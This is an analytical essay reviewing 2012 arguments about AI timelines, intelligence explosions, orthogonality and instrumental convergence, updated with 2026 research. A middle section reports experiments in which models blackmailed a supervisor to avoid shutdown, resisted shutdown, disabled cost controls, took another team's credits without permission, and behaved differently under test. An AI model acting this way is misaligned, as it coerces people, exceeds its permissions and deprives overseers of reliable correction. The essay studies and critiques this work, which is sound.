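The model can show that AI was unlikely to arrive in the next year or two, but not whether it was likely to arrive this century. The record fits a yearly chance of 1 percent and one of 0.1 percent almost equally well, and these give a 59 percent and an 8 percent chance of AI by the end of the century. A person's estimate therefore depends mainly on what they believed before looking at the record. Muehlhauser and Salamon accept this, and offer the model only as a starting point to revise in light of other evidence.

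The estimate also depends on the starting date. Suppose someone begins by treating every yearly chance of AI from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n years without AI, the probability of m more is then (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1), by Laplace's rule of succession. Counting from 1956, the probability of no AI by 2100 is 57 ÷ 145, which leaves a 61 percent chance of AI. Counting from 2008, when researchers held the first conference on artificial general intelligence, there are only four years without AI, and the chance rises to 95 percent.

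The model also treats each year as a coin toss unaffected by earlier ones, so it gives a breakthrough the same chance in 1957 as in 2012. But by 2012 there were far more researchers, with far better computers and half a century of results to build on.

### What might slow or speed progress

Muehlhauser and Salamon then list what could change the pace of AI progress. It might slow if computer chips stopped improving, if researchers had already made the easy discoveries, if society collapsed, or if people decided not to build such machines, which Chalmers had thought the most likely obstacle. It might speed up with more hardware, better algorithms, larger datasets, advances in neuroscience and more scientists. Companies would also want to replace workers with cheaper machines, and governments would want AI before their rivals had it.

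Some of these factors come with figures. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. Six years later a program called Deep Junior played at Kasparov's level using a hundredth of that, so algorithms can improve as dramatically as hardware, at least for one well-defined game. But most of the factors have no figures, and the list gives no way to weigh a possible halt in chip improvement against a possible race between states.

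Muehlhauser and Salamon think it would be misguided to be 90 percent confident either that AI will arrive this century or that it won't. They conclude that there is a "significant probability" that it will. They believe this claim is reasonable but say it is not scientific, because technological forecasting is not advanced enough.

### A test of past predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined how good forecasts of AI had been. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. They include his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, and he notes in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stood by that date.

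Predictions of when AI would arrive disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. About a third put it between 16 and 25 years after the time of writing, which is soon enough to make the subject seem important but late enough that a wrong guess is unlikely to embarrass the forecaster during their career. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The data did not support another popular suspicion, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of its end.

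Their best-known conclusion was that experts' predictions could not be told apart from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this rested on a spreadsheet error, which the authors acknowledged. The column they had read as "is this person an expert?" actually recorded how the person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the possible methods. Good and Kurzweil had ended up in both groups. Armstrong then compared the predictions again, this time by the forecaster's field:

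| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, though each is small. The most optimistic are those who chose to work on general AI, and people who expect it soon have more reason to choose that work. Public forecasters may also be unusual, since they give earlier dates than demographically similar people who answer surveys, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

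The correction does not remove a more general reason for doubt. Experts tend to predict well when they face the same kind of task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala add that people can often estimate how long a known amount of work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. For example, they say, nobody could predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unproved when they wrote.

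### The forecasts compared with 2026

Many early forecasts failed, including Good's. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, whom Armstrong and Sotala quote, was also wrong when he predicted in 2011 that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. Kurzweil's date of 2030 is still in the future, as is 2029, the year by which he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by conversing like a person.

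Human-level AI in the sense of the 2012 chapters does not exist in December 2026, since the best systems are still unreliable at some kinds of work that competent people do. But they are far ahead of Watson. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) that write and deploy software, browse the web and carry out whole workflows for their users. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040. With more than thirteen years left, its arrival by then is now a serious possibility. His estimate of a more than one-half chance by 2100 now looks cautious, as does Muehlhauser and Salamon's "significant probability".

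Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Counted from 2012, that means 2027 to 2037, which many people would now consider a reasonable guess. If AI arrives then, those who made that forecast in 2012 will have been right, but this would not show that their method was good, since people had been giving much the same interval for decades.

### The advantages of machines over brains

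Muehlhauser and Salamon begin their case that AI is dangerous by arguing that machines could become much more capable than people. A human brain has about 85 to 100 billion neurons and has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 75 metres per second, and neurons fire so slowly that the brain cannot quickly do any calculation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence. Electronic hardware sends signals and performs sequential steps much faster.

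Software can also be copied. Training another scientist takes decades, but once one machine can do a scientist's work, a second requires only another computer. Salamon and Bostrom expected the number of digital minds to grow until they filled the available hardware, which the machines might buy or hack into. Copies with the same goals would avoid many of the conflicts that make large human organisations inefficient. Programmers, or the machines themselves, could also edit a digital mind and test the result far more easily than anyone can alter a brain.

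These are all advantages in thinking, and an obvious objection is that gaining power over the world also takes time for experiments, materials for factories and, for most plans, other people's cooperation. Muehlhauser and Salamon answer mostly by analogy. People facing a superintelligence might be like the apes who watched humans invent farming, science and guns and then take over the planet, and who could never negotiate.

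The analogy shows that a difference in intelligence can decide which species is in control, but it is a single case, and humans needed many thousands of years to take over. Salamon and Bostrom give figures on how growth has sped up since. In early prehistory, humanity's productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and the modern world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes. Salamon and Bostrom claim only that technology will not necessarily advance at its present speed after AI.

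### Why greater intelligence need not bring better goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), which Muehlhauser and Salamon cite, argues against relying on intelligence to make a very capable machine kind, and therefore no threat. Its central claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi for ever.

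The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The main objection is the Kantian view that Chalmers leaned against but could not rule out. Bostrom's reply doesn't require that view to be false. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. A machine could likewise be superb at finding means to its ends, and just as powerful, without whatever faculty is needed to appreciate moral facts.

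J. Storrs Hall had suggested that clever machines might be more moral than people, because criminality falls as IQ rises among humans. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which the Springer volume prints as "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) reply that this pattern may result from features of human brains and societies that machines need not share. They also suspect that people expect virtue from intelligent machines because the word "intelligence" has pleasant associations, so they call a superintelligence a "machine superoptimizer".

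Bostrom's argument is convincing, but it establishes only what is possible. He acknowledges that his thesis does not mean it would be easy to give a machine any goal one likes. It also does not show which goals the machines people actually build are likely to have. Bostrom thinks simple goals would be easier to build in than human values, and this part of his argument depends on how engineers work.

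### Convergent instrumental goals

If a superintelligence could want almost anything, it might seem impossible to predict what it would do. Bostrom answers with what he calls the instrumental convergence thesis, developing earlier work by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Some aims would help an agent achieve nearly any final goal, so many different agents are likely to adopt them. Bostrom describes five:

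- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists in the future can keep working towards its goal.
- **Keeping its goals unchanged.** If someone alters what it wants, it will stop pursuing what it wants now.
- **Improving its own thinking.** Better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- **Better technology.** The agent can then get more of what it wants from the same materials.
- **Gaining resources.** Matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

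A modest goal may also be unsafe. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still increase the probability that it counted correctly, so it checks again and perhaps builds better checking equipment. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and no need to conserve resources, it has no reason to stop.

Bostrom qualifies nearly all of this. Software that can copy itself may not care whether any particular copy survives. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent that lacks cheap technology, or faces rivals as strong as itself, may find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort. The thesis is therefore strongest for a single superintelligence without serious rivals, which a very fast intelligence explosion would produce.

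### From convergent goals to extinction

Together, these claims suggest why extinction would be the default outcome. A superintelligence whose makers took no special care could have almost any final goal, and almost any goal would give it reason to seek more matter and energy and to prevent interference. People are made of matter, live on resources that have other uses, and might try to switch the machine off. It would therefore have reasons to remove them if it were powerful enough to do so, and no reason to spare them unless it valued human life.

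Salamon and Bostrom argue that an AI could threaten human survival without being hostile, just as people pave over forests because they have other uses for the land, not because they hate trees. They conclude that a sufficiently powerful AI would probably change the world so drastically that it could no longer support human life, unless the AI were carefully designed to prevent this. Muehlhauser and Salamon likewise expect self-improving AI to be harmful unless researchers first learn how to build what the institute called Friendly AI, which would have stable and desirable goals.

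In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out a gap in arguments about whether people could turn off a dangerous machine, and the same gap affects the argument that AI threatens human survival. The convergence thesis shows that surviving would help an agent achieve many goals, considered individually. But a real system may have several goals at once, and some of them, such as respecting what people want, could conflict with its survival. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also hinder many goals. The argument therefore also has to assume that the machine gives little or no weight to human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh human welfare.

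Bostrom's two theses do not supply that premise. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could care about people, and under the convergence thesis, it would then have reason to protect that concern from interference. The argument needs a reason to expect that people who tried to build such a machine would fail, and Muehlhauser and Helm try to provide one in their chapter.

### Why human values are hard to specify

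Muehlhauser and Helm ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years, demand a complete set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. It is dangerous because it is enormously powerful and follows rules literally, without the common sense people use to fill in what a rule leaves out.

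They then consider what such a machine might do under different moral theories. If it has to maximize pleasure, it might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat a single blissful moment. If pleasure means a particular kind of activity in human brains, the machine might alter everyone's brain to produce that activity constantly while they lie on the ground. A machine told to minimize human suffering could painlessly kill everyone, since no humans would be left to suffer. One told to satisfy people's desires might change those desires instead, as Chalmers had warned, particularly because different people's desires often conflict.

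Only one of these examples depends on people being killed. In several others, humanity survives but loses nearly everything that makes life worthwhile. That would still be an existential catastrophe, because the definition includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, but it resembles the "shrieks" in Bostrom's 2002 classification more than the "bangs". The chapter therefore gives stronger support to the claim that badly specified goals would be disastrous than to the narrower claim that they would cause extinction.

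Muehlhauser and Helm argue that using rules instead of goals would not make a machine safer. If a rule such as "do not harm humans" is separate from the machine's goals, they say, the machine will treat it as an obstacle and find a way round it. If the rule is one of the goals, someone has to define "harm" and "human" precisely, which brings back the original problem.

They also reject teaching a machine by example, because it may learn the wrong lesson. They quote a well-known story about an army project to train a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on the first photographs but failed on new ones. The tanks had been photographed on sunny days and the empty forest on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The quoted passage gives no date or names and cites no report, so the story is a useful illustration but poor evidence. The problem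 is real, though, and Thorstad cites later work on systems that performed well in training and then pursued the wrong goal elsewhere.

### The psychological evidence

Muehlhauser and Helm call the thought experiments "intuition pumps" and look to psychology for stronger support. In one experiment, men saw photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed each man a photograph and asked why he had chosen it, but sometimes they secretly gave him the one he had rejected. Very few noticed the switch, and the rest explained a choice they had never made. One said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had chosen looked solemn.

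Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated can behave similarly. When researchers showed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, he got up and left. When asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had not seen the word. Other experiments suggest that irrelevant things, such as a faint bad smell or whether a person feels clean, affect moral judgements. Brain studies indicate that people evaluate choices with at least two systems, one based on habit and another on thinking about consequences, and that the two can disagree.

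This is good evidence that people can't write down what they value just by looking inward, but it is weaker evidence about the values that matter most here. A man who can't remember which face he preferred still doesn't want to die, and people can say that killing everyone would be wrong without a complete theory of ethics. Muehlhauser and Helm would answer that a very powerful machine that followed instructions literally could satisfy any short list of prohibitions in some terrible way its writers hadn't considered. The danger of an incomplete list therefore depends on how literally the machine would interpret it.

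Machines seem less likely to take instructions literally now than they did in 2012. Language models usually interpret an ordinary request much as a person would, without anyone first defining "harm" for them. Muehlhauser and Helm were writing about a machine whose goals are specified in an explicit mathematical function, and they expressly set aside the systems of their day that learned from rewards. The orthogonality thesis still offers a reply, because a machine may understand what people meant without having the goal of doing it. But if machines can learn what people value, the problem becomes getting them to act on it reliably, and evidence that people can't describe their own values is less relevant to that.

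Muehlhauser and Helm did not think the problem was hopeless. They favoured an approach in which the machine works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this for the whole of humanity in 2004. The approach would allow for moral progress and might remove some contradictions between people's wishes. They admitted that no one knew whose values to use, which procedure to follow, or whether different people's values would converge.

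### Experiments on models' goals

No machine existed in 2012 on which to test these ideas, but researchers have since tested parts of them on language models. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The emails revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the study covered sixteen models from several companies.

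Schlatter and colleagues, whose study Thorstad also reviews, gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the instructions told them to allow it, the rate dropped to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

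These results have a simpler explanation than self-preservation. The models had been told to finish a task, and the shutdown would have stopped them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, found that three leading models completely stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. The same happened when the models learned that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them. A model that valued its own survival would have had a strong reason to resist in that case. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this ambiguity by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions instead of a single dramatic act.

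Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested models in more ordinary situations and under less pressure. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the model had to save the results of a computing job before a cost-control system ended the job. It could ask for an extension or disable the control. In another, it could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team without permission. Each task came in eight versions, which varied such things as monitoring, the stakes, and whether the approved procedure worked. Each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

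The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. They took the shortcut in roughly 17 percent of their runs, compared with about 2 percent for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 percent of the cases. The clearest influence was whether the models needed the shortcut to complete the task. When the approved procedure was blocked and only the shortcut would work, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the matched baseline. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

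The models broke rules more often when doing so was the only way to succeed, as one would expect from the convergence thesis. This gives some support to the idea that pursuing a task can produce unwanted behaviour without anyone intending it. But most models rarely broke rules, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to know why any particular model did. Some of the models' shortcuts were also ordinary rule-breaking rather than anything Bostrom listed.

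*Existential Indifference* offers another explanation for the cases that look like self-preservation. Models learn from text written by people who want to live, and may be imitating them. If so, these experiments show little about what a machine would conclude from its own goals. The behaviour would be closer to another possibility Bostrom mentions, in which a digital mind copied from a human brain inherits human motives. A system that imitates a frightened person could still do harm, but it would not be following the reasoning in the 2012 chapters.

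Thorstad objects mainly that the shutdown study involved no serious harm, so it can't show how a model would behave if continuing meant catastrophe. The 2012 argument is also hard to refute with present systems, which is a weakness in a book whose editors had asked for falsifiable claims. Salamon and Bostrom expected AIs with many different goals to imitate "safe benevolence while weak", because that would serve their purposes until they were strong. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and can behave differently when they do. Good behaviour in a test is therefore only limited reassurance, while bad behaviour supports the argument.

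### AI and other hazards in the two chapters

Muehlhauser and Salamon conclude that AI "poses an existential threat" to humanity, but they do not compare that threat with any other hazard. Their chapter treats other disasters as things that might slow research down, much as Chalmers's paper had treated them as defeaters. They advise that work on safety should advance faster than work on making AI more capable. A person could accept this advice and still think that engineered pandemics deserve more money.

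The editors did not ask how a singularity would rank among dangers to humanity either, although one of their fifteen questions was about its possible consequences for society. Salamon and Bostrom mentioned nuclear risk in 2011, but as one of the problems that greater intelligence might help to solve.

Muehlhauser and Helm come closest to ranking AI against other risks, but they do so within the story of the genie. They write that once the genie has announced its return, moral philosophy becomes a larger and more urgent problem than climate change or nuclear war. That is plainly true in the story, where the genie is certain to return on a date it has given and cannot be stopped. They consider an intelligence explosion analogous, but say only that many researchers have argued that one could happen within the next century. Applying the comparison to the real world would require some estimate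 of how likely an explosion is and how likely it is to go wrong, and they give neither.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter doesn't estimate how likely human-level AI would be to cause extinction. Their limits on confidence put the probability of such AI this century between 10 and 90 percent. For the risk from AI to match the 4 percent that the 2008 Oxford survey gave for extinction through war, the chance of extinction given human-level AI would have to be about 4 percent if the probability of such AI is 90 percent, and 40 percent if it is 10 percent.

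## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion hold?

Chalmers thought machines would go from human ability to far beyond it within decades, and the Singularity Institute's researchers thought it might happen much faster. Their case for exceptional danger depends heavily on that speed. If one system becomes vastly more capable than everyone else within a few weeks, nobody has time to correct its goals, build a rival or pass a law, so a mistake would probably be permanent. But if that progress takes fifty years, people can watch weaker systems go wrong and learn from them, as they have with aircraft and medicines.

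Part of the case still holds if progress is gradual. Intelligence could still serve almost any goal, and it would be just as hard to write down what people value. Companies and governments might also hand so many decisions to machines that people could no longer take them back, which would be an existential catastrophe even without an explosion. Gradual progress most weakens the claim that a machine could seize resources and resist being switched off with nobody able to stop it, since a machine that improved slowly would probably have rivals. The 2008 Oxford estimates, in which AI was as likely to kill everyone as to kill a billion people, would also be harder to defend.

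### Could machines keep improving?

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers's paper. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers counted about four that considered an intelligence explosion likely, eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that were wholly sceptical. He thought only three of the seven engaged with his arguments in detail.

One of these was by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who attacked Chalmers's idea of an extendible (easily improved) method of building AI. In a separate report, *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) argued that no such method exists unless P = NP. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time even when they are large, and NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check in a reasonable time. For example, checking whether a set of weights has been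 divided into two equally heavy piles only takes some addition. But finding such a division by trying every possibility could mean testing about a million for 20 weights and about a trillion for 40. Most computer scientists doubted that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem of this kind has a fast method.

McDermott's formal definition of an extendible method required each improved program to solve, in a reasonable time, all problems up to a certain size from one of the hardest classes in NP. Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't require such programs, only ones that vastly outperform humans, who can't solve the hardest of these problems quickly either. McDermott told Muehlhauser that he accepted this answer. A weaker worry remains that designing a better mind might also involve searching a huge number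 of possibilities, and that each improvement might then take much more work than the last.

McDermott also objected that the gains in intelligence could shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers answered that his argument assumes a minimum gain in every generation, but that assumption still needs support. He also admitted that he had no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible. He wrote that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, which links intelligence to design ability, and he found it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on it.

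Chalmers suggested that greater speed and numbers might be enough even if machines could not get much better at thinking. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this would require an enormous increase in speed. The Manhattan Project also had to build huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium. A faster thinker could have finished the theory sooner but would still have had to wait for the plants.

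A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument. A "superteacher" would be better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including teaching teachers, so it could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubted that a teacher who is 10 percent better can make their pupils 10 percent better at teaching, and thought the limits of the brain would probably cause diminishing returns. AI design may be different, since a designer can change the machine's "brain" too. But the parody shows that Good's reasoning does not establish an explosion without evidence about how much each improvement helps with the next.

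Chalmers made a partial concession on his opening premise, that human-level AI will exist within centuries. Shulman and Bostrom objected in their commentary that evolution may have produced intelligence only by luck. In response, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain emulation. He expected scientists to be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections by 2100. He allowed another century for the remaining details of the brain, and one more for the body and its surroundings.

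### What would explode?

Hutter (2012), an AI researcher, largely agreed with Chalmers in *Can Intelligence Explode?* but asked what "explode" would mean. He imagined a society of digital minds living in a simulated world. If someone doubled the speed of both the minds and their surroundings, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed slower. To people outside, the society's activity would become too fast to follow and might eventually be indistinguishable from random noise. If the extra computing power were used to add inhabitants instead, the society might become more capable, but no individual would become more intelligent.

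Hutter also considered whether intelligence has a maximum. He and a colleague had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had measured it mathematically on a scale from zero to one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, has the highest possible score. Taken at face value, an upper limit rules out an intelligence explosion, just as no one can improve on perfect play in noughts and crosses.

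But whether intelligence appears to explode can depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter noted that a machine's score, I, could be replaced with 1 ÷ (1 − I). Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, so ever smaller gains turn into an explosion. Hutter considered the original scale more natural for a game such as chess, but added that a tiny advantage might decide which agent survives or gains power, as a fraction of a second can decide a race. The danger from a machine depends more on its advantage over people than on how much its score rises.

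Hutter's distinction between inward and outward explosions is more directly relevant to the danger. In an inward explosion, machines turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and outsiders could watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, machines turn more and more matter into computers, so people would have to compete with the machines for resources and could probably do nothing but flee. Chalmers replied that even an inward explosion would probably affect the outside world. Hutter expected competition among digital minds to favour those that wanted more resources, which suggests that an explosion might not stay inward for long.

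### Are machines only the next generation?

The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers had made an ordinary expectation sound strange. Human abilities have grown throughout history, and the growth has accelerated, so Hanson expected minds far more capable than ours within centuries, even without Chalmers's premises. By figures that Hutter quotes from Hanson, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years after it, and has doubled every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another acceleration of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

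Hanson compared conflict between people and machines to conflict between generations. The young are often stronger than the old and could take their property, but mostly do not, partly because societies enforce contracts and pensions. Hanson proposed using similar contracts to pay the more capable machines to respect people's wishes. His commentary on Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, reproduced in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, made the related argument that their concerns depended little on whether humanity's descendants were artificial.

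Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timescale. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive, but not people as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He also thought that machines might be so powerful that humans had nothing worth offering them, and might have little reason to obey human law, citing what happened when invaders met indigenous societies.

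In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson answered that such a difference in power makes sense if one machine suddenly leaps ahead, but not if civilisation as a whole speeds up. Neighbouring generations have always had roughly comparable power, which kept their conflicts manageable. He saw no reason why future generations could not manage too, if they follow one another more quickly but still resemble their neighbours. To the objection that many more generations would be alive at once, he replied by imagining a slow-growing society in which people could preserve their brains in plastic, and a few from each generation were revived over the next thousand generations. He doubted that this would make conflict unmanageable.

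Hanson is right that "within centuries" does not imply a sudden difference in power, so Chalmers needed a further argument for one. But the comparison with generations is less reassuring for people who live through a rapid succession of machines. If each generation of machines lasts a year, a person will live alongside machines dozens of generations later. Hanson says that people have weak incentives to respect the wishes of distant ancestors, and everyone alive would then be in the position of a distant ancestor, whereas only a few people from each generation were in that position in his thought experiment.

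### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Hanson had earlier debated Yudkowsky on a blog they shared. Both expected machine intelligence to matter greatly, but Yudkowsky favoured a scenario in which a single, apparently harmless machine grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) concluded that the disagreement depended on the returns from "cognitive reinvestment", or using intelligence to build larger, faster or better-designed minds, and then using those minds to do the same again.

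He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The important quantity was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled after about 1,155 generations:

log 2 ÷ log 1.0006 ≈ 1,155.

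The number of neutrons in Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes, because the growth depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons released after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 even without the delayed neutrons, Yudkowsky writes, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return per generation would have been the same, but each generation would have been about 1,200 times shorter. The speed of an intelligence explosion would also depend on both the return from each improvement and how long each one takes. A machine that can rewrite its own software might improve quickly, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait for the factory to be built.

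Yudkowsky does not claim that AI must behave like uranium. He uses k as a metaphor to distinguish three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Return on reinvestment | Main argument for it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance | Cleverer machines are hardly worth building |
| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | The world economy, full of intelligent people reinvesting their discoveries, has grown roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually, perhaps until the economy doubles every month to year |
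| Explosion | Well above 1, with little delay | Humans evolved without exponentially increasing effort, and could never upgrade their own brains | One machine quickly gets far ahead |

In the fizzle scenario, a machine that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log(w). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of about 6.908. Reinvesting that gain raises the total gain to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky associates the combustion scenario with Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed this.

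Human evolution offers evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind. If each step had been exponentially harder than the last, the later stages might have taken much longer than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits in a footnote that this is extremely oversimplified. *New report*, the post announcing the paper, adds that the growth of hominid brains is evidence that larger brains were becoming more worthwhile, presumably because their wiring had improved.

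This is reasonable evidence that human-level intelligence is not an obvious ceiling. It is weaker evidence about what happens above that level, which evolution never reached. Humans may owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to a single change, the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations. *New report* lists this as one of the questions the paper examines. If that change accounts for most of the advantage, machines that already have access to human knowledge could not gain the same advantage again.

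Yudkowsky also lists the performance of chess programs over time as evidence that people interpret differently. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a review by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear growth in chess ratings. But the usual rating system, Elo, is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above another is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points ahead is expected to score a hundred. A steady rise in rating therefore means that the ratio of expected scores against a fixed opponent grows exponentially. The same record looks like the fizzle when measured by ratings and like exponential growth when measured by score ratios. Neither measure shows how good a chess program is at designing chess programs, which would be more relevant to an intelligence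 explosion.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has a strong grasp of the range of possible thinking algorithms, or of how hard it would be to improve a general AI by adding computing power or changing its software. He therefore doubts that anyone can predict the date of an intelligence explosion or calculate its course precisely. He hopes for an answer to the cruder question of whether self-improving AI would take off at all, but considers even this an open problem. He proposes that each side next write down its assumed returns mathematically and say which historical observations would refute them.

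In his explosion scenario, an AI first improves itself enormously and is then intelligent enough to work out how to predict the structures of proteins, which helps it build advanced nanotechnology. But in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction without general intelligence or self-improvement. Abilities can therefore arrive separately and in an unexpected order, which supports Chalmers's decision to treat the links between them as an open question.

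### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow, so he mainly objects to Chalmers's step from machines slightly above human level to superintelligence.

Thorstad begins by showing how much growth an explosion would require. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. He thinks exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion, and notes that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a model in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in under 18 months. But Chalmers allowed decades, and doubling every two years would produce a hundredfold increase in about 13 years, which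 is fast enough for his premise. Some of Thorstad's criticism therefore applies more to Bostrom's timetable than to Chalmers's.

Thorstad argues that claims of an intelligence explosion are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This example shows why a growth curve shouldn't be extended indefinitely. But Good and Chalmers proposed a mechanism for future growth instead of extending a past trend, so their argument also depends on whether that mechanism works.

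One reason the argument might not hold is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty newly approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014, but semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, so companies had to do far more of it.

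Thorstad says that this problem would affect machines too, because it comes from the subject rather than the researcher. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether growth would slow. At one doubling every two years, chips became about three million times denser between 1971 and 2014, while the human effort needed to keep improving them rose roughly eighteenfold. If machines had been doing the research, better chips would also have meant more research. Even a small fraction of a three-millionfold increase in computing would have more than supplied the extra effort, provided that the machines could do the work. Whether growth would slow therefore depends mainly on whether more computing produces that much more useful research.

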